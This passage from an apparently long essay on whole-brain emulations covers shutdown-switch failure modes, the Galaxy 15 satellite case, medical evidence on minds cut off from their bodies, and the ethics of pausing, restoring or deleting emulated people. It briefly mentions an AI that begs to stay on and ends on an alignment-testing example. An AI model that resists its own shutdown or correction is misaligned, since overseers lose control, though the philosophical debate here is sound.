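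A clock shared by the link and the switch is easier to overlook. Suppose the switch fires after ten seconds without a message from the body, and the host's clock jumps back by an hour. The link checks the time on each message and rejects new ones because they seem to come from the future, so the person is cut off. The switch uses the same clock, which now places the last accepted message almost an hour in the future, so it waits almost an hour before it starts counting to ten. For an emulation running at 100 times biological speed, that is more than four days of subjective time. Programmers who anticipate this fault can avoid it with a timer that never runs backwards.

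A bad software update can reach the link and the switch on the same day, because the two have to agree on what a message looks like and programmers will often change them together. A backup copy of the switch doesn't help if it receives the same update. Hauge and colleagues give a similar example, in which one operator calibrates every level sensor on a tank, so a mistake in the method affects all of them. They call the mistake the root cause and the use of a single operator the coupling factor, which does no damage by itself but lets one mistake spread to every sensor.

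The switch may also have failed long before the link did. An idle switch looks the same whether or not it works, so a fault can stay hidden until a test or an emergency. Hauge and colleagues call this a dangerous undetected failure. They recorded 279 of them in 1,120 shutdown valves, even though operators typically tested this kind of equipment once a year. If nobody tests the switch, a fault that appears in its first year will still be there in its tenth, and the figure of one failure in 1,000 demands is of little use.

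This last case can be a coincidence, but it can also have a shared cause, such as neglect. Operators who have stopped testing the switch may well have stopped maintaining the link. Published betas could miss some of this slow decay, because Hauge and colleagues counted failures as shared only if they were found in the same test or at about the same time in operation. They would not have counted two valves that corrosion disabled in successive years.

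A good diagram of the system would show a stop command that uses the body link or a power supply that feeds both parts, but not a bad update or an untested switch. The last two therefore seem more likely to survive in a system that competent people have carefully designed.

### The satellite that would not switch off

In 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to its owner, Intelsat, but went on transmitting for more than eight months. It relayed television and other services to North America from geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day. *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly* (Denig, Green and colleagues, 2010) dates the fault from Intelsat's reports, according to which the satellite last responded to commands before 09:48 UTC on 5 April.

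Galaxy 15 kept serving its customers, so Intelsat at first thought the fault was not very serious, according to The Space Review. The company had time to send a spare satellite, Galaxy 12, to take over before Galaxy 15 drifted too far out of place. But Galaxy 15's broadcasting equipment stayed on. According to SpaceWar's *Zombie satellite finally reboots itself*, the drifting satellite could interfere with the signals of satellites it passed, and Intelsat spent months working with their operators to protect their services.

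An ordinary command to turn off the broadcasting equipment had to go through the satellite's command system, which had stopped working. Intelsat tried and failed to shut the satellite down before it drifted past another one, AMC-11. The company then said it had not identified another specific method to try.

Intelsat expected the satellite to stop by itself eventually, because it would stop facing the Earth, its solar panels would turn away from the Sun, and its battery would run down. *Space Security 2011* (2011) records that the company first predicted this for late July or early August, then revised the estimate repeatedly. The satellite was still transmitting in December. Secure World Foundation (2011), an organisation that works on the safe use of space, told a United Nations committee that Galaxy 15 drifted past the satellite SES-1 between 4 and 18 December. On 6 December its interference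 briefly interrupted a data feed to the US National Weather Service.

The battery ran out on 23 December, 262 days after the fault began. The command unit then reset, "as it was designed to do", and the satellite soon began accepting commands, according to Intelsat's statement in SpaceRef's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*. Engineers put the satellite in safe mode, which stopped it from transmitting to customers or interfering with its neighbours. By then it had spent nearly nine months drifting among the satellites that provide television to the Americas (Clark, 2010, *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15*).

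Orbital Sciences, which built the satellite, had blamed space weather in April, and a large magnetic disturbance had occurred 48 minutes before the fault. But according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*, Intelsat vice president Toby Nassif told reporters in January 2011 that the problem now appeared to lie in the firmware of the systems that handle commands and send back data on the satellite's condition. The two explanations are compatible if the disturbance triggered a weakness in the firmware.

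A single failure on Galaxy 15 left Intelsat unable to steer the satellite or switch it off, because both commands had to travel over the same broken channel. The broadcasting equipment could keep working without commands, just as a brain model can keep running without anybody reading its output. The fault seemed mild at first because the service looked normal. A reset that needed no message from the ground finally restored control.

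An emulation would be much easier to rescue in some ways, because a technician can walk into a data centre and disconnect a machine, whereas nobody could visit Galaxy 15. Intelsat knew about the satellite's fault almost at once but couldn't fix it. With an emulation, the more likely problem is that the operators could fix the fault in minutes but wouldn't know about it.

In other ways an emulation would be worse off. Galaxy 15 recovered because it lost power, which data centres prevent with mains electricity and backup generators. The satellite lost nothing important when it reset, whereas a sudden power cut could erase an emulated person's recent experiences or delete the person entirely. An emulation running at 100 times biological speed would also experience the satellite's 262 days out of control as nearly 72 years.

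### The accident as a fault tree

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through the events that could produce it, joining them with "and" where the accident needs all of them and "or" where any one is enough. In words, a mind runs on without a body and nothing stops it if all three of these things happen:

- The body link fails, because its channel breaks, or its program crashes, or its machine loses power, or a clock error or bad update stops it.
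- The brain model keeps running, because its own machines still have power and nothing makes it wait for the body.
- The switch doesn't stop the brain model, for any one of these reasons:
  - Nothing detects the fault, because the monitor has only old data from the body, or a clock error delays it, or its program has crashed, or it depends on a request that the person can't make.
  - The stop command doesn't arrive, because it has to travel over the broken link, or the machine that should send it has no power.
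  - The command arrives and has no effect, because of a bad update or an old fault that nobody found.

A broken channel, a crash, a power loss, a clock error or a bad update can each make both the link and the switch fail. When one event can cause both failures, an analyst can't simply multiply their probabilities and has to count the shared event once. Giving the switch its own machine, power supply, clock and channel would remove most of these shared causes. A bad update could still affect both for as long as the same people write and install their software.

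## What might a mind without a body experience?

If the body link and the shutdown switch both fail, the brain model keeps running. Whether the person would experience anything, and what, is a question for psychology and neuroscience. They might experience nothing, either because emulations are never conscious or because a mind cannot exist without a body. The brain model might fall into something like dreamless sleep, or it might dream. A person who stayed awake might hallucinate, grow calm or panic, possibly all within a few hours.

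The evidence comes mostly from people who lost part of the contact between brain and body, or nearly all of it for a while. All of them still had a beating heart and blood carrying oxygen and hormones to the brain. In most of them, the brainstem, the stalk at the base of the brain, also kept the rest of the brain awake. An emulation might have none of these, or it might have simulated versions that could crash along with the simulated body.

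### Healthy people with very little to sense

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid students to lie idle on a soft bed in a sound-damped cubicle, wearing translucent goggles and cardboard cuffs over their forearms and hands. The 22 young men in the first published study (Bexton, Heron and Scott, 1954) had vivid imagery, struggled to concentrate and lost track of time and place. They also did worse on mental tests afterwards.

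Time's *Twilight of the Brain* describes some of the hallucinations. One student watched a raft carry giant false teeth down a river, and another felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm. Two felt they had a second body lying beside them on the bed. Some students lasted six days, with short breaks for food, while others quit after one day despite the $20 wage. The hallucinations stopped as soon as the students left, but headaches and trouble studying sometimes lasted another day.

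The goggles let in light but no shapes, so the students' eyes still received a signal. Heron's later work suggests that such unchanging stimulation produces more hallucinations than darkness and silence do. If so, a broken body link that sends an emulated person a steady, meaningless signal could be more disturbing than one that sends nothing.

It is hard to know how much of this came from the deprivation itself. Orne and Scheibe (1964) tried to produce the same symptoms without deprivation. They put 20 male students, one at a time, in a small, well-lit room for four hours with two comfortable chairs, a sandwich and some optional sums. The students could hear birds and passing cars. For ten of them, the experimenter wore a white coat, took a medical history and asked them to sign a release form. The room had a red alarm button and a visible tray marked "Emergency Tray". The other ten met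 an experimenter in ordinary clothes, who told them they were the control group.

The students who expected trouble tended to experience it. Some reported that the walls wavered or that a light's hum grew as loud as a jackhammer, and one pressed the alarm. As a group, they did worse than the control group on 13 of 14 test measures, although only six of those differences were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. They looked to the experimenter as if they were "almost being tortured", while most of the control group sat quietly or added numbers. The experimenter knew which group each student was in, so that impression deserves less weight than the test scores.

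Orne and Scheibe point out that their experiment can't show what real deprivation does, because nobody in it was deprived. It does show that fear can cause many of the symptoms. An emulated person would have good reason to be frightened if they knew that a switch should have paused them within seconds and noticed that it hadn't.

In flotation, a person lies in the dark in warm, very salty water, with little to see, hear or feel. In a study published in 2018, Justin Feinstein and colleagues had 50 people with anxiety or stress-related disorders float for an hour, and most came out much calmer. Having little to sense is evidently not unpleasant in itself, at least for an hour, but these people expected to enjoy floating, had chosen to do it and could climb out whenever they liked.

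Hallucinations don't require fear either. Lotfi Merabet and colleagues (2004) blindfolded 13 healthy volunteers for five days. Ten saw things that weren't there, mostly after the first day, ranging from spots of light to faces and landscapes. They understood that the visions weren't real. A brain that loses its visual input seems to generate images of its own, and an accurate emulation would presumably do the same. But the volunteers could still talk, walk about and touch the furniture, which must have made it much easier to tell what was real.

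These people all still had bodies. Even a floater feels their breathing, heartbeat and the position of their limbs, so these studies are most relevant to an emulation that no longer senses the outside world but still receives signals from a simulated body.

### People who can't move

A patient with locked-in syndrome resembles an emulation that still receives sensations but can't send commands. Damage to the brainstem, often from a stroke, cuts almost all the nerve fibres that carry commands to the muscles. Usually the only movements patients can make are blinking and moving their eyes up and down, but they can hear and are fully conscious.

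Many patients with locked-in syndrome describe a better life than most people would guess. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites a survey by Bruno and colleagues (2011) in which 72% of 65 patients said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest, and 7% wished for euthanasia.

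People with locked-in syndrome who report being happy seem to remain so. In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) followed 39 patients for six years, and nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life. How disabled they were at the start was not related to how they rated their lives at the end. In *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note that patients' quality of life is better than relatives and carers assume.

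These figures are a reason not to judge other people's lives from outside, but they are much weaker evidence about an emulated person whom nobody can reach. Everyone who answered these surveys could communicate, and people who were too ill or too miserable to take part are missing. The patients also had visitors, and satisfaction with relationships is a large part of the positive findings.

Even people who can communicate don't always report pain. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients said they were in pain, and most of those 25 had not told clinical staff. Eighteen were receiving some treatment and described it as moderately effective. An emulated person in pain could not tell anyone and would get no treatment.

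A few patients lose their eye movements too. Doctors then can't communicate with them or even tell whether they are conscious, as Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, point out. (A BCI, or brain–computer interface, turns brain activity into commands for a machine.)

At least one man remained aware after motor neurone disease had taken away all his voluntary movement. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes how surgeons placed two small arrays of electrodes in the parts of his brain that control movement. A computer turned the firing of nearby neurons into a tone, and he learned to raise or lower the tone to mean yes or no.

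He then used this to spell. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* describes how the patient chose a group of letters and then a single letter from it, and had to confirm each choice by making it a second time. He managed about one letter a minute, and used it to tell his carers what he needed and to write messages to his family.

The man's thoughts remained coherent even though he could no longer act on them. This is only a single case, though, and he could still hear. The method depended on his hearing because he learned it by listening to the tone. If an emulation had lost its hearing along with everything else, its rescuers would have to find another way to get sound into the brain model, as Dennett's technicians did with Brahms.

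### When sensations and commands both go

In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves that connect the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body. This is probably the closest natural equivalent of losing the body link, because the worst cases paralyse every muscle and block much of the incoming sensation but leave the brain unharmed. Bayne, Seth and Massimini used it in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) as one of several approximations to a mind with no contact with the outside world.

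Some of these patients can look dead because they lose even the reflexes that doctors use to test for brain death. But their brain scans are normal, and an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, shows either ordinary wakefulness or mild slowing. While they can still communicate, many report vivid dreams and intense hallucinations, some like those people have in sensory deprivation tanks. As the paralysis continues, their sleep-wake cycle breaks down. Those who recover tend to be confused and remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious, in an altered state, while showing no outward sign of it.

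Bayne and colleagues also mention a patient who stayed conscious after several illnesses had together removed sight, hearing, touch and all movement. Such patients are very rare, and many survivors can't describe the worst of it. But the existing reports suggest that a brain that loses its body can stay awake, at least for a time, and drift between clear thought, dreams and hallucination.

Ketamine anaesthesia can also block sensations from the outside world and the body, so thoroughly that patients stop responding and surgeons can operate. Some patients are still conscious, and after waking they describe vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. Because the drug acts on the brain itself, we can't tell how much of the terror comes from being disconnected and how much from the chemistry.

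Other anaesthetics can leave a patient awake without anybody noticing, partly because surgical patients often receive a second drug that paralyses their muscles. Anaesthetists can check for this with the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the paralysing drug, they inflate a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of that hand, and then they ask the patient to squeeze. In a 2017 study, Robert Sanders and colleagues did this with 260 patients. Twelve, or just under 5%, squeezed on request, and five of those signalled that they were in pain. None of the patients the researchers interviewed afterwards remembered it.

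The technique can miss people who are dreaming or too confused to follow an instruction, because they won't squeeze. It also requires a working hand, which a disconnected emulation doesn't have. The lack of memories matters more here. If engineers restore an emulated person's body and the person remembers nothing of the past week, they may still have had experiences during that week.

### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

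The patients so far, with Guillain–Barré syndrome or under anaesthesia, had whole brains that could later reconnect with the world. Bayne and colleagues asked whether consciousness could exist in brain tissue that has permanently lost every connection to senses and muscles. They call such a case an island of awareness. One candidate is the tissue isolated by hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, performed mostly in children. Surgeons cut the nerve fibres that join the diseased half of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to everything else. The isolated half stays in the skull with its blood supply. The child wakes up and lives with the other half, but nobody can find out by asking whether the isolated half is conscious.

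*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports EEGs from ten awake children, recorded before surgery and between about seven months and three years after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Afterward, large, slow waves appeared over the isolated cortex, at fewer than two cycles a second, like those in deep sleep.

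To compare this with ordinary sleep, Colombo and colleagues used a number called the spectral exponent. An EEG is a mixture of slow and fast rhythms, and the fast ones are weaker. Roughly, the power *P* at a frequency *f* follows

*P*(*f*) ∝ *f*<sup>*k*</sup>

where *k* is the spectral exponent and is negative. If *k* is −1, the signal has 10 times as much power at one cycle a second as at ten, and if *k* is −2, it has 100 times as much. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics. It has also given sensible answers for people who are conscious but cut off, such as locked-in patients and people dreaming under ketamine.

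In all ten children, the exponent of the isolated cortex became more negative after surgery. Its average was between the values for the two deepest stages of sleep in recordings from 44 healthy children. The isolated cortex therefore looked deeply asleep, and had stayed that way for months or years, while the connected half looked awake, as it had before the operation.

Slow waves suggest unconsciousness because large groups of neurons fall silent together for a moment during each wave. This interrupts the long, complicated exchanges between brain regions that many researchers think consciousness needs. People's reports are consistent with this explanation. In a recent survey of research on people woken from the deepest stage of sleep, about 70% said they had been experiencing nothing.

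That leaves about 30% who had been experiencing something, which is one reason slow waves don't prove that experience is absent. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious even though their EEGs are full of slow waves. A scalp EEG can also miss a small patch of cortex that is awake while its surroundings sleep. The isolated cortex in this study was also diseased and showed signs of slowing before the operation. Colombo and colleagues therefore say only that their results fit absent or reduced awareness. That seems right, and perhaps a little cautious, since the waves they recorded resemble a type associated with reports of no experience.

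Brain scans are less clear. An earlier paper, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, reported that scans of the isolated hemisphere in two children matched those of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied the default-mode network, a set of brain regions that become active together when people daydream or remember. They scanned 26 patients but could test only eight isolated hemispheres, because the others had too much damage in the relevant areas. The network was still present in those eight, but the regions that normally quieten when it is active did so less than in healthy people.

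Bauer and colleagues call this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so they don't claim that consciousness is present. Even "necessary" may be too strong. Colombo and colleagues point out that the network can persist in coma and deep sleep, and can break down in psychedelic states during vivid experiences. If both are true, finding it in an isolated hemisphere is very weak evidence either way, and the EEG is better evidence.

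A stronger test would be to give the isolated cortex a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its response is. This measure, the perturbational complexity index, has detected consciousness in people who were dreaming or under ketamine and couldn't respond at the time. Both research groups suggest using it on isolated hemispheres, though a pulse carries some risk in a brain prone to seizures. An emulation would be much easier to test, since a program could stimulate any simulated neuron and record all the others.

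The result would still need interpreting. The index works in humans because researchers can check it against people's later reports, but nobody knows whether the same threshold applies to an emulation. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), a reply to Bayne and colleagues, questions whether a measure of complexity captures subjective experience at all. Even a reliable test would show only that someone was conscious, not whether they were calm or terrified.

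### It depends on what the emulation includes

The connected hemispheres of the same brains suggest that most emulations wouldn't fall asleep as the isolated hemispheres did. The surgery cuts all connections between the two hemispheres, yet in the ten children the EEG of the connected one showed no significant slowing. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated hemisphere slows down mainly because it has lost its inputs from deeper structures, including the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. An emulation of a whole brain would still have those structures without a body, so it would be more like a patient with Guillain–Barré syndrome than like an isolated hemisphere.

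A simpler emulation might copy only the cortex and leave out deeper structures such as the brainstem. Whether anyone would be conscious then depends partly on what those structures do. Bayne and colleagues explain the disagreement with the example of a forest fire, which lightning can start but so can a cigarette. If the brainstem only switches the cortex on, something else could do so instead, such as a signal from the host. If the brainstem is part of what produces consciousness, a cortex without it would experience nothing, however active it was. Some evidence suggests that the deeper structures do more than switch the cortex on. *Situational Understanding in the Human and the Machine* mentions children born without a cortex who still respond to objects placed in their hands.

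Suppose a signal from the host can replace signals from the body. A constant signal would be easiest to program, but it might leave the person unable to fall asleep. In a living brain, the drive to sleep comes from chemical changes and from cells that a simplified emulation might leave out. Someone stuck without a body would then not even have the relief of a few hours of unconsciousness each night. This is speculation, but while the body link still works, a designer could check whether the emulation ever gets sleepy.

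What the person experiences also depends on where their heartbeat and breathing are simulated. A designer could simulate the heart and lungs as part of the body, in which case they would stop when the body crashed, or alongside the brain model, where they would keep running. Keeping them running seems kinder, because the person would still feel their own breath, as a floater does. If they stopped, the effect could be harmless or horrible, depending on the last value the brain model received. The urge to breathe depends largely on carbon dioxide in the blood, so if the link kept repeating a high reading, the person could feel that they were suffocating and never pass out.

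Unlike a living brain, the 2024 fly model is silent without input. Shiu and colleagues set the resting voltage of every neuron at −52 millivolts and the firing threshold at −45. Without input, the equations hold each resting neuron at −52, so a network that starts at rest stays at rest. Even when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 200 times a second, the highest rate the modellers used, only 455 neurons respond, or about one in 280.

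If the input stopped partway through, some activity might continue. Each neuron's voltage drifts back towards rest within a few hundredths of a second, and a single spike is too weak to trigger another neuron unless the two share at least 160 or so synapses. (That figure is calculated from the published equations and is not given by Shiu and colleagues.) But a loop of neurons could in principle keep itself going by passing spikes around. The paper mentions a similar model in which a ring of cells reproduces the fly's sense of direction in roughly this way.

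Modellers can choose to simulate the brain's activity at rest, as a faithful human emulation would have to. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier, smaller model that does this for 20,089 neurons.

The table sets out the nearest evidence for several designs. All of it assumes that an emulation can be conscious.

| What keeps running after the link fails | Nearest case | What the person might experience |
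|---|---|---|
| A network with no activity of its own, started from rest | The 2024 fly model | Nothing |
| Cortex alone, with nothing to keep it awake | Hemispherotomy | Probably little or nothing |
| A whole brain with blank input | Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome | Clear thought, dreams and hallucinations |
| A whole brain receiving a steady, meaningless signal | The McGill experiments | The same, perhaps with more hallucinations |
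| A whole brain that still has a simulated heartbeat and breathing | Flotation | Calm at first for someone who expects rescue, fear for someone who doesn't |
| A whole brain that still receives all its sensations | Locked-in syndrome | Ordinary consciousness, without any way to act |

The first two rows describe emulations that leave out much of the brain. More faithful emulations are further down the table, and a person inside one is more likely to be awake when the link fails.

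The cases are much weaker evidence of how such a person would feel after a month. The McGill students lasted at most six days. Locked-in patients can live for years and many adapt, but they have company. Bayne and colleagues raise the possibility that a brain can stay conscious without outside input, but only for a short time. If so, a long disconnection would end in confusion or sleep rather than years of clear thought. That would limit the suffering, but it might also leave little of the person to rescue.

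### Does a mind need a body?

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists would reject most of this discussion because they think a mind is something that a living creature does with its whole body, in an environment. The brain is an essential part of that process, but it doesn't contain the mind. If they are right, an emulation that loses its body and its world has no experience at all, including fear.

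A mind evidently doesn't need to act on the world, or receive much from it, at every moment to have experiences. A dreaming person barely senses the room and can't move most muscles, yet can spend what feels like an hour running from a bear. Guillain–Barré syndrome provides stronger evidence, because some patients remember being conscious while the disease blocked their nerves.

Defenders of the embodied view reply that the dreamer and the patient both have living bodies, which keep their brains working through blood, hormones and temperature as well as through nerves. Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli argued in 2011 that any vat able to keep a brain working normally would have to do so much of this that it would amount to a substitute body. On that argument, a brain in a vat could be conscious, but only because the vat would serve as its body.

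This is hard to test on living tissue. Bayne and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Vrselja and colleagues removed pig brains from the skull up to four hours after death and restored some activity in their cells for several hours. The brains showed no sign of global electrical activity, but they were bathed in a solution that suppresses it. An experiment without the suppressant would be a better test, but also much more disturbing.

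For an emulation, the argument depends on how much of the body's upkeep the software reproduces, and whether that upkeep runs in the brain model or the simulated body. If the brain model includes its own hormones, temperature and blood chemistry, then by Thompson and Cosmelli's reasoning it may still have enough of a body to support a mind after the link fails. If all of these belonged to the simulated body and stopped with it, the embodied view predicts that experience would stop too. Most current theories of consciousness instead hold that it depends only on the brain, in which case experience may continue.

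A more modest version of the embodied view says that a brain must have had a body at some point to become conscious. This could rule out consciousness in the small clumps of human brain tissue that scientists grow in laboratories, which have never sensed anything. It would not rule out consciousness in an uploaded adult, whose brain learned to see, move and feel pain in a body before anyone copied it.

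## Is switching off a rescue, a pause or a death?

If a person stays conscious after losing their body, stopping the program ends the ordeal. Depending on how the switch stops the program, the person may also lose an afternoon, a year of memories or the rest of their life. How bad each loss would be is mostly a philosophical question, so the evidence consists of arguments, thought experiments, a comparison with surgery and a few opinion surveys.

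All of this assumes that an emulation can be somebody. In a 2026 position paper, Bekkers and Ciaunica say that whether it is permissible to unplug an AI that begs to stay on depends on one's metaphysics. They think a living subject needs a self-sustaining boundary between its inner life and the outside world. On this view, switching off an emulation harms nobody if it has no such boundary.

### Slowing, sedating and pausing

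Slowing an emulation leaves the person awake and makes the outside world seem to speed up. Sedation, if anyone can make it work, would be much like ordinary anaesthesia. Neither gives much reason to doubt that the person survives.

Pausing an emulated mind is stranger than sleep or general anaesthesia, because it stops all activity in the brain model. The brain stays active in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, though anaesthesia changes its activity. People go to bed and agree to operations without thinking they will die, so they accept losing consciousness for a while, but this doesn't show that anyone could survive a complete halt.

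A rarer kind of surgery is a better comparison. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) imagines a patient with an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, about to burst deep in his brain. Surgeons cool the brain until its neurons stop firing so that they have time to clip the artery, and the patient later wakes as if from an anaesthetic. Surgeons already do something similar in some operations on the aorta, the main artery from the heart. They cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity disappears and then stop the circulation, usually for less than an hour. Patients wake with their memories, and their families accept them as the same people. The comparison isn't exact, because some chemistry continues even in a cold brain, but it is good evidence that people can survive a halt in their brain activity.

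A person experiences no time passing during a pause. Someone paused in the middle of a sentence would finish it on resuming, whether a second or a century had gone by. A pause therefore stops suffering without treating it. A person paused in a panic resumes in the same panic, so the operators need to repair the body link before they resume the program.

### When nobody intends to end the pause

The philosopher Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap on brain emulation, told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is usually bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it is always "the irreversible stopping of experience and identity". By that definition a pause isn't death, even if it lasts a thousand years, because somebody could still restart the emulation.

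But a common account of why death is bad makes an endless pause look just as bad. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that death harms people by depriving them of the good things they would otherwise have had. A pause that never ends deprives them of the same things. Suppose a company pauses someone in 2080 and a fire destroys the storage in 2130. It is hard to say whether the person died in 2080 or 2130, but they lost the same future as if the company had deleted them instead of pausing them.

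The difference between deletion and an indefinite pause is therefore the chance that somebody will end the pause. That chance falls over time. If fire, bankruptcy or an obsolete file format gives the operators a 1% chance of losing the stored person each year (an invented figure), the chance that the person still exists after a century is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

and somebody must then still want to resume them.

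Bernard Williams argued instead that death is bad because it frustrates the desires that give people a reason to go on living. On his account, a pause can do harm much sooner. Someone who wants to finish a book and watch their daughter grow up can still finish the book after a year's pause, but they will have missed a year of her growing up.

### Going back to a checkpoint

Suppose engineers discover that an emulated person has spent a week without a body. They could restore a checkpoint from just before the accident, and the person who woke up would be calm and remember nothing of that week. Sandberg calls this kind of loss a partial death and says it doesn't seem as bad as an ordinary death.

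In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) describes a conscious robot called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident in August and is restored from a backup made in March. She has to retake her knitting course, and a friend tells her what she missed. Schwitzgebel compares her to a video game character who returns to a save point. If her last backup were ten years old, she would lose much more. If it dated from when she was five, the accident would be much more like an ordinary death, because the child in the backup would probably grow into a very different adult. He suggests that death may become a matter of degree.

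If so, losing one terrible week matters little and is perhaps even a kindness. People already accept something similar when doctors use sedatives that stop patients from remembering an unpleasant procedure. But the brain that went through the procedure is still there afterwards, while a restore erases the version of the mind that lived through the week.

Schwitzgebel's story gives a reason to think this matters. Suppose Shriya committed a crime in July and was then restored from a backup made in March. The restored Shriya could point out that if somebody had put the backup into a second body straight away, that second Shriya would not have been guilty of the July crime. The actual case differs only in that the backup started running later.

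If this argument works for guilt, it seems to work for survival too. The restored emulation would be a second branch, which split off when the checkpoint was made. The person who spent a week without a body would vanish rather than be rescued, and somebody who had not suffered would wake up in their place. Operators can postpone this question by saving the distressed version before they restore the earlier one.

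### Which of them is the same person?

On the psychological view of personal identity, which philosophers associate with Derek Parfit, a future person is you because their memories, intentions and character follow from yours. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, adds that on this view they are you only to the extent that their thoughts are connected with yours. The bodily view instead requires the same living body or brain. It implies that an uploaded person is somebody new who remembers being the person whose brain was scanned.

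Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley have defended branching identity, the view that one person can continue as several. On this view, each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending any of them is a death. Kenneth Hayworth puts more weight on memories, and on his view deleting a branch may sometimes be permissible if the memories persist elsewhere.

The table applies these views to an emulation. For the bodily view, it treats the host's machines as the emulation's body, which extends a theory meant for living things.

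| What the operators do | Psychological view | Bodily view, with the host as the body | Branching identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then resume on the same machines | The person survives | The person survives | The person survives |
| Pause, then resume on different machines | The person survives | The person dies and a new one begins | The person survives |
| Restore a week-old checkpoint on the same machines | The person survives but loses a week | The person survives with amnesia | The person who lived through the week dies |
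| Delete one of two copies that separated a year ago | One year of a life is lost | A person dies | A person dies |
| Delete the only version and every checkpoint | The person dies | The person dies | The person dies |

The bodily view implies that moving an emulation to another computer kills the person. That is hard to believe, because data centres routinely move programs between computers and the person would notice nothing. A defender could reply that this only shows that a program has no body in the relevant sense, but then the view leaves open what would count as an emulation's survival.

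Even people who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later, disagree about whether uploading would revive someone. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked them whether an optimal emulation would be a real revival, for the respondent or for someone they knew who had signed up. Of the 22 people who replied, 13 mostly or fully expected that it would be and three leaned that way (73% in total). Four mostly or fully expected that it wouldn't be and one leaned that way (23%). One was unsure.

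The survey had so few respondents that each one accounts for more than four percentage points of the result. The researchers found them through a conference and professional networks and expected them to be more optimistic than other scientists. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Of them, 40.1% called the trip death and 35.2% called it survival.

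These surveys asked whether the original person lives on, not whether deleting the emulation harms anyone. Someone who thinks the original died in the scanner can still believe the emulation is a new person with a life to lose. Asking the emulation wouldn't settle whether the original lives on. One respondent pointed out that a faithful copy of an enthusiast for uploading would still be enthusiastic, and a faithful copy of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn what it was.

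Kent thinks the psychological view may be the best available for now, but warns that science could complicate it. Before anyone knew about DNA, a reasonable person might have said that being a child's father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. Genetics then revealed a further fact about fatherhood that many people care about. A future theory of consciousness might likewise reveal that a person can have only one true successor. Operators can still act on such a discovery if they have paused or saved an emulation, but not if they have deleted it.

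### Can deletion be murder if there are copies?

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) imagines a climber who makes backup copies of herself before a dangerous trip, returns unharmed and finds the copies an expensive nuisance. He asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither, and leaves the question open.

If the copies have never run, "neither" seems right. They have had no experiences of their own, and the climber still has all the desires and memories they contain. They would not have had a future either, because she had no plans to run them. It would be worse if somebody else destroyed them while she was still on the mountain. Schwitzgebel argues that whoever deletes Shriya's backup wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs it and never finds out.

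*Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of a paper by Sandberg, raises the harder question of what happens if someone kills one version and leaves others running. A copy that has run separately for a year has friends and plans that the other versions lack, so deleting it frustrates desires that nobody else has. Under branching identity, this is plainly a killing. On the psychological view, it is still serious but looks more like destroying a year of somebody's life.

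Two copies might also go through identical states at the same time. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, switching off either copy would take nothing away from anyone.

The existence of a safe copy can't excuse deleting a stranded emulation. When an emulation loses its body link, its input differs from that of any copy whose link still works, so the two stop being identical. The stranded emulation has then lived through something that no safe copy has. Dennett's brain and its computer duplicate diverged after a much smaller difference.

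Aaronson suggests that physics may prevent anyone from copying a brain perfectly, which would be one way out of all these puzzles. He adds that the awkwardness of the puzzles is no evidence that it does. Even if it does, this would help only biological people, since anyone with access to an emulation on an ordinary digital computer can copy it exactly.

### The argument from wrongful destruction

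Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that deleting emulations could wrong a great many people. In their example, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure her goals are safe, its engineers test her in simulated situations, erase her memories and adjust her when she chooses badly, and delete many copies of her.

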